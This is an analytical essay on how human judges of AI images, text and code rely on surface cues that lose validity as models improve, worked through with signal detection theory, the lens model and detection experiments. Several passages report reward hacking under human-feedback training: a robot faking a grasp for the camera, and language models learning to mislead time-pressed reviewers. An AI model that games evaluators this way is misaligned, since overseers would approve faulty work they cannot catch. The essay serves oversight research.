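# Why human judges of AI outputs rely on surface cues that disappear as models improve

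## What the question is and the terms it needs

People who judge AI output often rely on surface cues. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) lists several from early AI-generated portraits: distorted teeth, glasses that merged into the face, ears that did not quite attach, and backgrounds that bled into hair and skin. A viewer who knew about these errors could pick out such a portrait without understanding the software that made it. Newer systems make these errors far less often, so a viewer who looks for them usually finds nothing.

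A reviewer checking whether an AI-written program is correct might start by running it on a simple input, and can reject it immediately if it crashes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes reviewers who worked in much this way. They wrote a few simple tests and scanned the code for lines likely to crash, such as one that reaches outside the bounds of a list. A wrong program that fails the first test takes little skill to reject, but one that passes every test the reviewer thought to write is much harder to catch, and the reviewer may approve it in good faith.

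As models improve, the familiar signs of bad output may disappear, and the remaining faults may be ones that judges never learned to look for.

### Cues, and what makes a cue useful

A cue is any observable feature of an output that a judge uses to infer something not directly visible, such as where the output came from or whether it is correct. The merged glasses are a cue to origin, and the crash is a cue to error. A surface artifact is a cue that comes from a limitation or habit of the current generation of models, such as a malformed hand or a word that chatbots overuse. Many cues are not artifacts. For example, a date that contradicts a reliable record counts against an answer whether a current or future model wrote it.

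Cue validity is how strongly a cue is related to what the judge wants to know. Cue use is how strongly the judge's decisions depend on the cue, regardless of its validity. Either can change without the other, because validity depends on the outputs being judged and use depends on the judge.

Suppose a judge must pick out 100 AI portraits mixed with 100 photographs. The generator botches the teeth in 80 of its portraits, while the photographs all show normal teeth. If the judge labels every image with bad teeth as AI-made and every other image as a photograph, she catches 80 of the AI portraits. Good teeth are also informative, because only 20 of the 120 images that have them are AI-made. Now suppose a newer generator botches the teeth in only 1 of its 100 portraits. Bad teeth still identify an AI portrait, but they are rare, and good teeth are nearly worthless as a sign of a real photograph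 because 99 of the 199 images that have them are AI-made. If the judge keeps using teeth in the same way, she misses 99 of the 100 AI portraits.

### Judging origin and judging correctness

An origin judgment is a decision about whether an item came from an AI system or from a person or camera. A correctness judgment is a decision about whether an AI's answer, program or argument is right. People easily confuse the two, partly because the word "detect" fits both. But an AI-made portrait may be flawless and a student's own essay may be full of mistakes, so a cue that helps with one judgment can be useless for the other. For example, a stock phrase may show that a chatbot wrote a paragraph, but it is very little help in judging whether the paragraph is true.

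The loss of cues also affects the two tasks differently. The target is whatever the judge is trying to catch, which means AI-made items in origin judgments and faulty outputs in correctness judgments. When an image generator gets better at teeth, every portrait it makes is still AI-made, so there are as many targets as before and they are harder to see. When a model stops writing obvious bugs because it has become better at programming, many of the faulty programs disappear too, so there are fewer targets to catch.

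In a hypothetical example, an older model gets 40 of 100 programs wrong and a reviewer catches 30 of them. A newer model gets 8 of 100 wrong and the reviewer catches 2. The reviewer's catch rate falls from 75% to 25%, but the number of faulty programs that get through also falls, from ten to six. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't by itself prove that people are worse off. Whether they are better off depends on what the faulty programs do, since a subtle fault in a payment system may do more harm than ten clumsy ones in a toy program.

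Ground truth is the correct classification, known independently of the judge. In an origin experiment, a researcher who generates a portrait already knows that it is AI-made. Correctness is harder to establish, because somebody has to write a thorough set of tests for a program, and there may be nobody who can quickly settle whether a long argument or a new research result is right. This is probably one reason why most of the evidence on vanishing cues concerns origin judgments. Supervising AI systems, however, depends on correctness judgments. An engineer who reviews a model's code already knows that a model wrote it and needs to know whether it works. Findings about portraits may well hold for programs, but showing this takes separate evidence.

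### RLHF and scalable oversight

Developers use human judgments of AI output to train models as well as to evaluate them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating their ratings, score highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs behaviours, such as a backflip, that people can recognise but struggle to write down as a formula. They showed a person two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. From many choices they built a reward model, a network that predicts a score for any piece of behaviour. A wider gap between two clips' scores should mean a higher probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. The program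 then practised to raise its predicted score while people judged new clips. Language models go through a similar process. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps: people rank a model's possible answers, developers combine the rankings where several people ranked the same answer, they use the result to build a reward model, and they adjust the language model to give higher-scoring answers more often.

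In one of the roles Coyne distinguishes for people who rank AI outputs, their judgments serve as evidence about some fact, such as whether an output is true. This evidence can be no better than the cues the judges rely on. Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors spent an average of three to five seconds on each comparison, which is enough time to look at a backflip but would be too little to check a proof.

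*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as just one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. Where a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers now base the reward directly on the result of the check. They also use AI models in place of human raters, which saves labour. However, a 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort the training.

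Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not reliably check unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), focuses on how to train models well when human attention is limited. Reviewers can face both problems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent may act faster than a person can review its work or may operate outside the reviewer's expertise. The proposed remedies mostly use AI to help the human judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer and a person decides between them. In critique, one model points out problems in another's output.

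These remedies have seen little use. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that they know of no documented case in which a leading AI developer uses such a protocol in production. They also note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Either problem would give reviewers more reason to rely on surface cues, because they would lack the time to read everything closely or might have no other way to judge the work.

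### Three ways a cue disappears

The simplest way for a cue to disappear is through general improvement. A better image generator draws hands properly, even if its developers never considered human judges. In CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?*, from July 2026, an AI expert says that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes have largely disappeared as the technology has improved. In correctness judgments, this is the benign case, because when a model stops writing a certain kind of bug, the fault disappears along with the sign of it.

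A cue can also vanish through curation, which means choosing which outputs the judge sees. A person who generates ten portraits and posts the best one has removed the merged glasses from view, though the generator produces them as often as ever. Gilbert mentions that the psychologists behind one face test also screened out images with obvious flaws beforehand. If a developer runs a model's programs through automatic tests and shows a reviewer only those that pass, this removes real faults, but only of the kinds the tests cover. The reviewer may then think better of the model than its full output warrants.

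The remaining way is to train the model against the judge's own approval, as RLHF does. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a video of the standard illustration, a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects. A person watched clips of the robot on a screen, all from a single viewpoint, and chose the ones that looked most like grasping. During training, the robot came to place its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding it. The judge couldn't tell this from a real grasp, so both earned approval, and the fake grasp was easier to learn. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which gave the evaluators a better cue for judging depth.

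On any task, training a model to win judges' approval removes the signs of a fault that they can see, but it may leave the fault itself. Suppose judges give lower ratings to programs in which they spot a certain kind of bug. The reward model learns this pattern, and training makes programs with visible bugs of that kind less likely. A program can avoid the penalty either by not having the bug or by having one that the judges don't find, and the reward is the same in both cases. Training may still remove the bug, because writing a correct program is often the easiest way to produce one that looks correct. But the reward doesn't require this, so the result can mislead judges even if neither the developer nor the model intends to deceive them.

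Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that are easy to confuse: whether an output is correct, how a person under time pressure rates it, and how an automatic stand-in for that person scores it. A model can exploit the gap between the stand-in and the person, for example by producing nonsense that scores well. People notice this kind of failure when they look at the outputs, and new ratings can correct it. The gap between the person's rating and whether the output is correct is harder to deal with, because people who check the output again in the same way will not find the error.

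Training a model on judges' ratings makes the cues behind those ratings less valid. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising machine behaviour, summarizes in the usual way by saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the version that matters for AI training, in which an objective seems closely correlated with success at a task until strong optimization breaks the connection. The cues that judges rely on most are affected most, because they have the largest effect on the ratings. General improvement doesn't target the ratings, so a cue that a judge finds after an ordinary upgrade may stay useful for some time, but feeding the judge's ratings back into training helps make it less reliable.

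A single product can combine all three. A company may release a more capable model, train it on user ratings and show customers only the outputs that passed a filter. Someone who notices that the obvious mistakes are gone cannot tell from that alone which process removed them, or whether the less obvious mistakes are gone too.

### The claim in four parts

The idea that human judges depend on surface cues that fade as models improve combines four claims. Evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

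1. Judges use surface cues.
2. Those cues lose validity as models improve.
3. Judges do not shift to better cues.
4. Judges do not notice that their judgments have got worse.

An experimenter can test whether judges use a surface cue by changing the cue, leaving the rest of the output alone, and seeing whether the verdicts change. Asking judges for their reasons is easier but less reliable, because people may cite a cue that played no part in their decision. Testing whether a cue has lost validity doesn't require judges, only counts of how often it appears in targets and non-targets for older and newer models.

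The claim that judges do not shift to better cues is harder to define precisely, because it assumes that better cues exist. If a new generation of portraits contains no visible trace of its origin, a judge who does no better than guessing has not failed to adapt. Training could help only where a better cue exists and judges ignore it. A fair test must therefore first establish that the outputs still contain distinguishing information and that a person could use it.

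Whether judges notice that their judgments have become less reliable is a question of calibration, the agreement between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. A reviewer who notices can slow down, ask for a second opinion or refuse to sign. If she remains as confident as ever, she will do none of these things, and the people who rely on her approval will have no warning either. The full worry is justified only if all four parts hold, and they might hold for judgments of origin but not of correctness, or the reverse.

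## What signal detection theory predicts when a cue stops working

A reviewer who starts approving more faulty programs may have become worse at telling them from sound ones, or she may see the difference as well as ever but want more evidence before she rejects a program. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in statistics and the psychology of perception in the early 1950s, measures these two changes separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory also predicts what happens when a judge keeps relying on a cue that has stopped working.

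### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, each program gives the reviewer an overall impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions vary because some sound programs look odd and some faulty ones look clean. The impressions from sound programs form a normal curve, and those from faulty programs form another that sits higher on the suspicion scale and overlaps the first. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so if the average sound program is at 0, the average faulty one is at d′.

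The reviewer flags every program that looks more suspicious than some threshold, k. Because the curves overlap, she will make mistakes wherever she puts it. An experimenter can't observe her impressions or her threshold, but can count her hit rate, H, and her false-alarm rate, F. The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. The false-alarm rate is the part of the sound curve that lies above k, so Z(F) = −k. The hit rate is the part of the faulty curve above k, and since that curve is centred on d′, Z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

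d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

The criterion, c, is the distance from the threshold to the point where the two curves cross, which is halfway between the averages at d′/2. Adding the two expressions gives Z(H) + Z(F) = d′ − 2k, and therefore:

c = k − d′/2 = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approval, and a negative c means she leans towards flagging. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign when calculating c, which reverses these meanings.

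Percent correct depends on both d′ and c. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two people who study 25 faces and then try to pick them out from a set that also includes 25 new ones. Participant A recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, so 84% of A's answers are right. Participant B recognises 98% of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old, and gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of 2, so their memories are equally good, but B calls a face familiar on much weaker evidence (c is −1 for B and 0 for A). Someone who recognised 74% of the old faces and mistook 26% of the new ones for old would get the same percent correct as B, but with a d′ of only about 1.3.

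A test that contains only targets is worse, because anyone who says yes to everything gets full marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this to people who check AI-assisted work. A test that scores only the errors they catch rewards suspicion, so it should also include true but surprising statements and penalize reviewers who "correct" them. Such tests usually contain few errors, and a reviewer who catches all three of three has a hit rate of 1, for which Z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors in the test, which makes her rate 3.5 out of 4, or 0.875.

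A loss of sensitivity and a shift in criterion call for different remedies. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion, so a remedy for failing eyesight or attention to detail wouldn't address it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) draws the same distinction for people who accept or reject an AI's recommendation after reading a record of the steps behind it. A longer and more rigorous-looking record might make errors harder to see, which would lower d′, or it might give the reader more to doubt, which would shift c. Overall accuracy can't separate these two effects. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an AI's recommendation can change how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, even where the usual performance measures look the same.

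Training results need the same care. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) found that training mainly reduced false alarms, where people mistake real images for AI-made ones. In earlier studies, people caught more AI-made images after training but also wrongly flagged more real ones.

### The lens model

A low d′ may mean that the cues contain too little information or that the judge is using them badly. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed the lens model to separate these explanations. In the model, a person uses a set of imperfect cues to judge something she can't observe directly. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) illustrates this with a tourist in Manhattan who estimates the heights of skyscrapers from the number of floors, the height of nearby buildings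 and the remembered height of the building she lives in. Brunswik called cue validity "ecological validity" and cue use "cue utilization". Achievement is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.

Later researchers turned the model into an equation. They fit one weighted sum of the cues to the truth and another to the person's judgments, and compare the two:

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rᵢ + C × √[(1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rᵢ²)]

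- G, matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 when the judge weights the cues in the best proportions.
- Rₑ, predictability, is how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the truth.
- Rᵢ, consistency, is how closely a weighted sum reproduces the judge's own verdicts. It falls if she treats the same evidence differently on different days.
- C covers anything the judge gets right, or wrong, in a way that no weighted sum captures, such as a cue that matters only in combination with another.

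Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, leave C out because earlier research put its average at only 0.08. Achievement then roughly equals matching times predictability times consistency. They illustrate this with a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The ratings had almost exactly zero correlation with how long the patients lived. That could happen because the slides held little information about survival (low predictability), because the pathologists gave weight to the wrong features (low matching), or because they rated similar slides differently (low consistency).

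When a cue loses validity, predictability falls unless another cue replaces it. This loss comes from the outputs, so a judge can't recover it by using the existing cues more skillfully. Matching falls when a judge's weights are out of date, and she could recover that loss by reweighting the cues. Consistency may not change, since she can apply an obsolete rule as reliably as before. A single change in the outputs often causes both losses, because weights that were right for the old outputs become wrong for the new ones.

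Whether the weights catch up probably depends a good deal on feedback. In the standard learning experiments, participants find out after every guess whether they were right. Scholten and colleagues cite a review of 86 lens model studies, which concluded that people in these experiments reach high achievement even with noisy cues, though they apply their rules inconsistently. People who know little about a task tend to start with the most noticeable cues, which may not be the most valid. Feedback is scarcer in ordinary work. Physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, because the patient doesn't return or the case stays uncertain, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. A reviewer who approves a subtly faulty program may not learn of the fault for months, if ever.

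The equation uses one set of weights for the whole period, so if a new model arrives halfway through, the result will be an average that describes neither half. A researcher would need to fit the equation separately for the periods before and after the new model arrived.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer judges programs by two cues. The surface cue is how clumsy the code looks, and it separates faulty from sound programs by 2 standard deviations. The deeper cue is how the program seems to behave when she traces an unusual input through it by hand, and it separates them by 1 standard deviation. Each cue has the same standard deviation among faulty programs as among sound ones, and the two cues vary independently within each group.

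She does best with two such cues by weighting each in proportion to its separation, so she doubles the surface reading and adds the deeper one. Sound programs average 0 on this score. Faulty programs average (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5. The standard deviation of the score is √(2² + 1²) = √5, or about 2.24, so d′ = 5/2.24 = 2.24. She puts her threshold midway, at 2.5. This is 1.12 standard deviations from each average, so she catches 87% of faulty programs and wrongly flags 13% of sound ones.

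The reviewer then starts judging a new model, whose faulty programs look as tidy as its sound ones. The surface separation falls from 2 to 0, while the deeper cue works as before. She scores programs the same way and keeps her threshold at 2.5. Faulty programs now average only 1 on her score, so she catches 25% of them. She still wrongly flags 13% of sound programs, because those look the same as before. Her d′ is now 1/2.24, or 0.45.

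A reviewer who moved all her weight to the deeper cue would have a d′ of 1. If she set her threshold to keep false alarms at 13%, she would catch 45% of the faults. The drop in d′ from 2.24 to 1 therefore comes from lost validity, which neither reviewer can avoid with these two cues. The further drop to 0.45 comes from outdated weights. The old cue now makes the first reviewer's judgments worse, because she still doubles its reading, which is pure noise and obscures much of the information she could get from the deeper cue.

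The lens model equation splits the loss in the same way. If the reviewer's score is treated as her judgment and half the programs are faulty, predictability falls from 0.75 to 0.45 when the surface cue stops working, and matching falls from 1 to 0.49. Consistency stays at 1 because she applies the same formula every time. Achievement therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.22. If she moved all the weight to the deeper cue, matching would return to 1 and achievement would rise to 0.45. Training could produce that gain, but any further gain would require a new cue, such as the result of an automatic test.

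### A bias towards approval that the judge did not adopt

The reviewer's criterion was 0 before the new model arrived, because her threshold lay where the curves crossed. With a hit rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 13%, the formula now gives c = −½(−0.67 − 1.12) = 0.89. Her threshold is still at 2.5, but the curve for faulty programs moved down, which moved the crossing point from 2.5 to 0.5. An experimenter might mistake the change in c for a change in the reviewer and conclude that she had become lenient, perhaps because she had come to trust the model.

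In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulate the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on which way the small tails at its ends point. Their simulated observers saw lines of 5 and 7 centimetres, perceived each one as 13% longer or shorter than it was, and always answered "long" if the line seemed to exceed 6 centimetres. The illusion changed c but not d′, even though the observers' rule stayed the same. Simulating a changed rule instead of an illusion produced similar values of d′ and c.

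In the reviewer's case, only the curve for faulty programs moves, and both d′ and c change. Witt and colleagues, whose simulation shifts both curves together, say that when only one curve shifts, the effect appears in d′ and c reflects the decision rule alone. That is not true of c as the standard formula defines it.

AI outputs could easily produce the same pattern as the illusion. Suppose the surface cue keeps its separation of 2, but a newer model makes all its programs, sound and faulty, look tidier by one standard deviation. The reviewer can tell them apart as well as before, but fewer programs of either kind reach her old threshold. She now catches 59% of the faulty programs and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, which again gives a c of 0.89.

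| Situation | Faults caught | Sound work flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 87% | 13% | 2.24 | 0 |
| Surface cue stops working, reviewer changes nothing | 25% | 13% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Surface cue stops working, all weight moves to the deeper cue | 45% | 13% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| All programs look tidier, reviewer changes nothing | 59% | 2% | 2.24 | 0.89 |

A reviewer who became more lenient with the old model's programs, raising her threshold by 0.89 standard deviations, would produce the same figures as the last row. So a measured bias towards approval is weak evidence about the judge unless the experimenter also knows how the outputs changed. The experimenter can check by mixing some of the old model's programs in with the new ones without telling the reviewer. If she still catches 87% of the old faults and flags 13% of the old sound work, her rule probably hasn't changed.

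### When faults also become rarer

Suppose the share of faulty programs falls from 50% to 5% at the same time as the surface cue stops working.

Out of 1,000 programs from the old model, 500 are faulty. The reviewer accepts 66 of these along with 434 sound programs, so 13% of what she accepts is faulty. The new model produces 50 faulty programs in 1,000. She accepts 37 of these along with 825 sound ones, so about 4% of what she accepts is faulty. The faulty share of her accepted programs falls by about two-thirds, even though she has become much worse at telling faulty programs from sound ones.

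The improvement comes almost entirely from the better model, however. If nobody reviewed anything, 5% of the programs in use would be faulty, so her reviews lower the rate by less than one percentage point. A reviewer as good as she used to be would lower it to under 1%. Her flags have also become much less useful. With the old model, 87% of the programs she flagged were faulty. Now she flags about 138 programs in 1,000 and only 13 of them are faulty, so an engineer who investigates her flags will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten and may have good reason to stop listening to her.

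Percent correct shows almost none of this. She judged 87% of programs correctly before and judges 84% correctly now, because almost all the programs are sound and she still judges those as she did before. Someone who approved every program without reading it would be right 95% of the time.

Rarer faults also change where the threshold should be. If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, a reviewer who sees 19 sound programs for every faulty one should flag a program only when its score is at least 19 times as likely to come from a faulty program as from a sound one. With a d′ of 1, she would then catch fewer than 1% of the faults, so reviewing at this level of skill makes sense only if a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm. The earlier calculation holds her catch rate at 25%, which may be too high, since people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

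### What happens if the assumptions fail

The formula for d′ removes the effect of the threshold only if both curves are normal and have the same standard deviation. Researchers can't check this with a yes-or-no test, and Stanislaw and Todorov particularly doubt that the standard deviations are equal. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted two curves to fingerprint examiners' decisions and found that the curve for matching prints was about one and a half times as wide as the curve for non-matching ones. On those curves, the standard formula gives a d′ of about 3.3 at the threshold the examiners used and about 3.0 at a threshold one standard deviation lower, even though their ability to tell prints apart is the same.

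The distributions could depart further from normal curves in the middle of a change. Suppose one in five faulty programs still looks clumsy in the old way and the other four look tidy. The reviewer with the old weights now catches 37% of the faults, for a d′ of 0.80. If she doubled her threshold to 5, she would catch 13% and flag about 1% of sound work, and her d′ would be 1.11. Neither number describes her well, because her d′ is 2.24 for the clumsy faults and 0.45 for the tidy ones. A test that includes many clumsy faults will overstate her ability. An experimenter who asks reviewers how confident they are, instead of asking for a yes or no, can estimate the hit rate at many thresholds. Wixted recommends the area under the resulting curve as a measure that relies less on the shape of the distributions.

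The assumption that the cues are independent matters more. Suppose they have a correlation of 0.5 among sound programs and again among faulty ones. With these separations, the deeper cue then adds nothing, because among programs that look equally clumsy, sound and faulty ones give the same deeper reading on average. A sensible reviewer would ignore it and would never have learned to trace unusual inputs by hand. Her d′ is 2, nearly as high as before. But when the surface separation falls to 0, her d′ also falls to 0, and she flags 16% of faulty programs and 16% of sound ones. The deeper cue could now give her a d′ of at least 1. A judge can therefore come to depend completely on a surface cue by reasonable steps, and the independent case in the worked example understates how much she can then lose.

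A cue's separation can also fall below zero. Hard tasks may lead a model both to write longer, better-presented programs and to make more mistakes, in which case tidiness would be a sign of faults. In the independent case, suppose the surface separation goes from 2 to −1, so that faulty programs look tidier than sound ones. On the reviewer's old score, faulty programs average (2 × −1) + 1 = −1, which is below the average for sound programs. She catches 6% of the faults and wrongly flags 13% of sound work, and her d′ is −0.45.

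A negative d′ means that the judge does worse than chance. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to sampling error or to people who mix up the two answers, and those explanations are the first to consider in a small test. But outdated weights can also produce a negative value that persists however many judgments the experimenter collects. The outputs may still contain information that separates good from bad. A reviewer who treated tidiness as a warning sign and weighted both cues equally would have a d′ of 1.41, more than anyone could get when the surface cue was merely useless.

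In RLHF, people often choose the better of two outputs. This choice involves no threshold, so leniency can't distort it, but lost sensitivity can. In the standard theory, the chance of choosing correctly is the share of a normal curve that lies below d′/√2. Given one sound program and one faulty one, the reviewer with the old weights picks the sound one 94% of the time while the surface cue works, and 62% of the time when it has no validity. When the cue's separation is −1, her sensitivity is negative and she picks the sound program only 38% of the time. A reward model trained on choices like hers would learn to score faulty programs higher than sound ones.

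## Experiments in telling AI-made images and text from human work

Signal detection theory predicts what happens to a judge when a cue loses validity, but only experiments can show whether cues do lose it. This is easiest to test by asking people whether a human or an AI made something, because researchers can show them the output of old and new generators side by side.

### Older and newer image generators

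Das compares older and newer image generators for the research group Epoch AI in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*. US adults recognised about 71% of the images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator that first appeared in 2022, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025.

These are hit rates, so they depend on how readily people answer "AI" as well as on how well they can tell AI images from photographs. If viewers saw the old and new images mixed with the same photographs, they had a single false-alarm rate, so the fall from 71% to 54% must reflect lower sensitivity. The drop is about 0.45 in d′, whatever the false-alarm rate was. Das describes 54% as close to chance, but whether it is depends on the false-alarm rate. Viewers who also flag 54% of real photographs are guessing, while viewers who flag only 20% of them have a d′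 of 0.94.

A hit rate of 50% is easy to mistake for guessing. In *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, Razak (2026) asked 33 high-school art students to judge six AI-made and six human-made artworks. The students recognised exactly half of the AI-made works, which Razak equates with random guessing. However, they judged 59.8% of all the works correctly, so they must have mistaken only about 30% of the human-made ones for AI-made. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, which is poor but better than chance.

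Research on faces is consistent with Das's figures. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that people detected older synthetic faces more easily than newer ones, which sometimes looked more realistic to them than photographs. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) warns that cues that worked on images from generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, may not work on those from newer diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise.

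Högemann, Betke and Thomas tested pictures without people in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, so participants couldn't use hands or teeth as cues. In April 2025, they showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Twenty-five were photographs, and five came from each of five openly available generators. Everyone saw images from all the generators mixed with the same photographs, so one false-alarm rate applies to every generator, and the published rates give a d′ for each.

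| Source of the images | Share judged AI-made | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Kolors | 87% | 1.34 |
| Playground v2 | 83% | 1.17 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 74% | 0.88 |
| Playground v2.5 | 68% | 0.71 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 29% | −0.32 |
| Real photographs | 41% | |

Participants judged 41% of the real photographs to be AI-generated, but only 29% of the images actually generated by FLUX.1-dev.

The table is weaker evidence about how recognition changes between model generations. Participants recognised images from Playground v2.5 less often than images from its predecessor, Playground v2, but with five images from each, the difference isn't statistically reliable. The two FLUX.1 models come from the same family and developer, yet participants recognised images from one far more often than images from the other. Recognition also varied widely between individual images. Because people tended to agree about each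 image, Högemann and colleagues estimate that their 5,200 judgments contain about as much information as 197 independent ones. FLUX.1-dev was still reliably harder to recognise than three of the other four generators. This shows that images from some generators contain far fewer usable cues than images from others, but it doesn't show that release date is the reason.

The reasons participants gave also differed by generator. For most generators, they still mentioned mistakes such as a window that failed to reflect a palm tree or shadows at impossible angles. For FLUX.1-dev, they wrote that a street looked artificial, that everything was too neatly arranged, or that the image made them uncomfortable. Högemann and colleagues suggest that people are relying less on specific errors and more on a general sense that an image is too perfect. They also point out that FLUX.1-dev attracted only 35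 of the 511 comments, but that count means little by itself because the survey asked people to explain why an image looked AI-made, and few people thought these images did. Participants left comments for roughly 23% of the FLUX.1-dev images they flagged and 29% of the flagged images from the other generators, which is not a large difference.

"Too perfect" may also be a poor replacement for the old cues. The real photographs in this study came from Unsplash and Pixabay, two free stock-photo sites, and many stock photos are polished too. This could be one reason participants flagged so many of the real photographs.

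### Why scores from separate studies look so similar

Published accuracy figures show no clear trend over time, although they should fall if people are losing their cues. Högemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pocol and colleagues in which people were right 61% of the time about images from two older generators, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. Participants in the study by Högemann and colleagues were right 63.7% of the time about images from newer generators. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report a 62% success rate across about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online game. According to PC Gamer, the game used 350 real images and 700 from generators such as DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion 3 and Midjourney v6.

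Högemann and colleagues think the steady scores could mean that people are getting better at spotting anomalies as generators improve. This is possible, but the way researchers choose test images could also keep scores steady. Researchers learn little from a test on which everyone scores 95%, so they tend to leave out the images that are easiest to recognise. If every team chooses images that are difficult but not impossible to classify, scores will stay in the same range however much the generators improve.

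How well people detect AI images also depends on the subject. Roca and colleagues found that people did best with portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. Högemann and colleagues cite one earlier study that agrees and another in which people did better with landscapes than with faces. Even recent AI portraits can still be recognisable. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), young adults scored far above the near-chance average from a recent review of deepfake studies. A trend across model generations is therefore believable only if one study compares them on the same kind of picture.

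### Which cues people use in images

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what people notice. The researchers ran a public website in 2024 where 50,444 people made 749,828 judgments. For the main phase, they generated more than 3,000 images of people with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, kept 450 that didn't look artificial at first glance, and mixed them with 149 photographs.

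Visitors recognised 76% of the AI images and 74% of the photographs, for a d′ of about 1.35. Among those who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, which only about 1% would manage by guessing. Visitors had chosen to come to a website about detecting fakes, so they may have been more interested in the task than most people. But the 76% and 74% exclude the 68 AI images and 4 photographs that more than 90% of visitors judged correctly, and visitors would have scored higher with those included.

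Kamali and colleagues sort the faults into five types:

- Anatomical faults, such as extra fingers or an overlong neck.
- Stylistic artifacts, such as waxy skin or a cinematic glow.
- Functional faults in objects, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket.
- Violations of physics, such as shadows that point in different directions.
- Sociocultural faults, such as swimsuits at a funeral.

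Visitors focused on anatomical faults, although functional faults were more common. The researchers found functional faults in 59% of the 218 AI images that fewer than 80% of visitors recognised, anatomical faults in 51% and stylistic artifacts in 39%. But when visitors explained why they thought an image was AI-made, 61% of their comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional faults. In the terms of the lens model, this looks like poor matching between the weight people gave each kind of fault and how often it occurred.

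The comparison is rough because the comments covered easy images as well as hard ones, and a language model sorted them into types. People may also give reasons that played no part in their decisions. Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation. People can use a fault only if they see it, and a malformed hand usually stands out more than a badly strung tennis racket. Kamali and colleagues found that nearly a third of the images with functional faults had recognition rates between 40% and 60%, compared with just over a fifth of those with anatomical or stylistic faults.

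Viewing time affected how well people used these cues. After the first five images, the website randomly limited how long each image stayed on the screen. With one second to look, visitors correctly identified 72% of both AI images and photographs. With five seconds, they correctly identified 77% of both. Longer viewing raised their accuracy on AI images to 82% at 20 seconds but did not improve it on photographs. The proportion of AI images that fooled most viewers fell from 43% at one second to 17% at 20 seconds.

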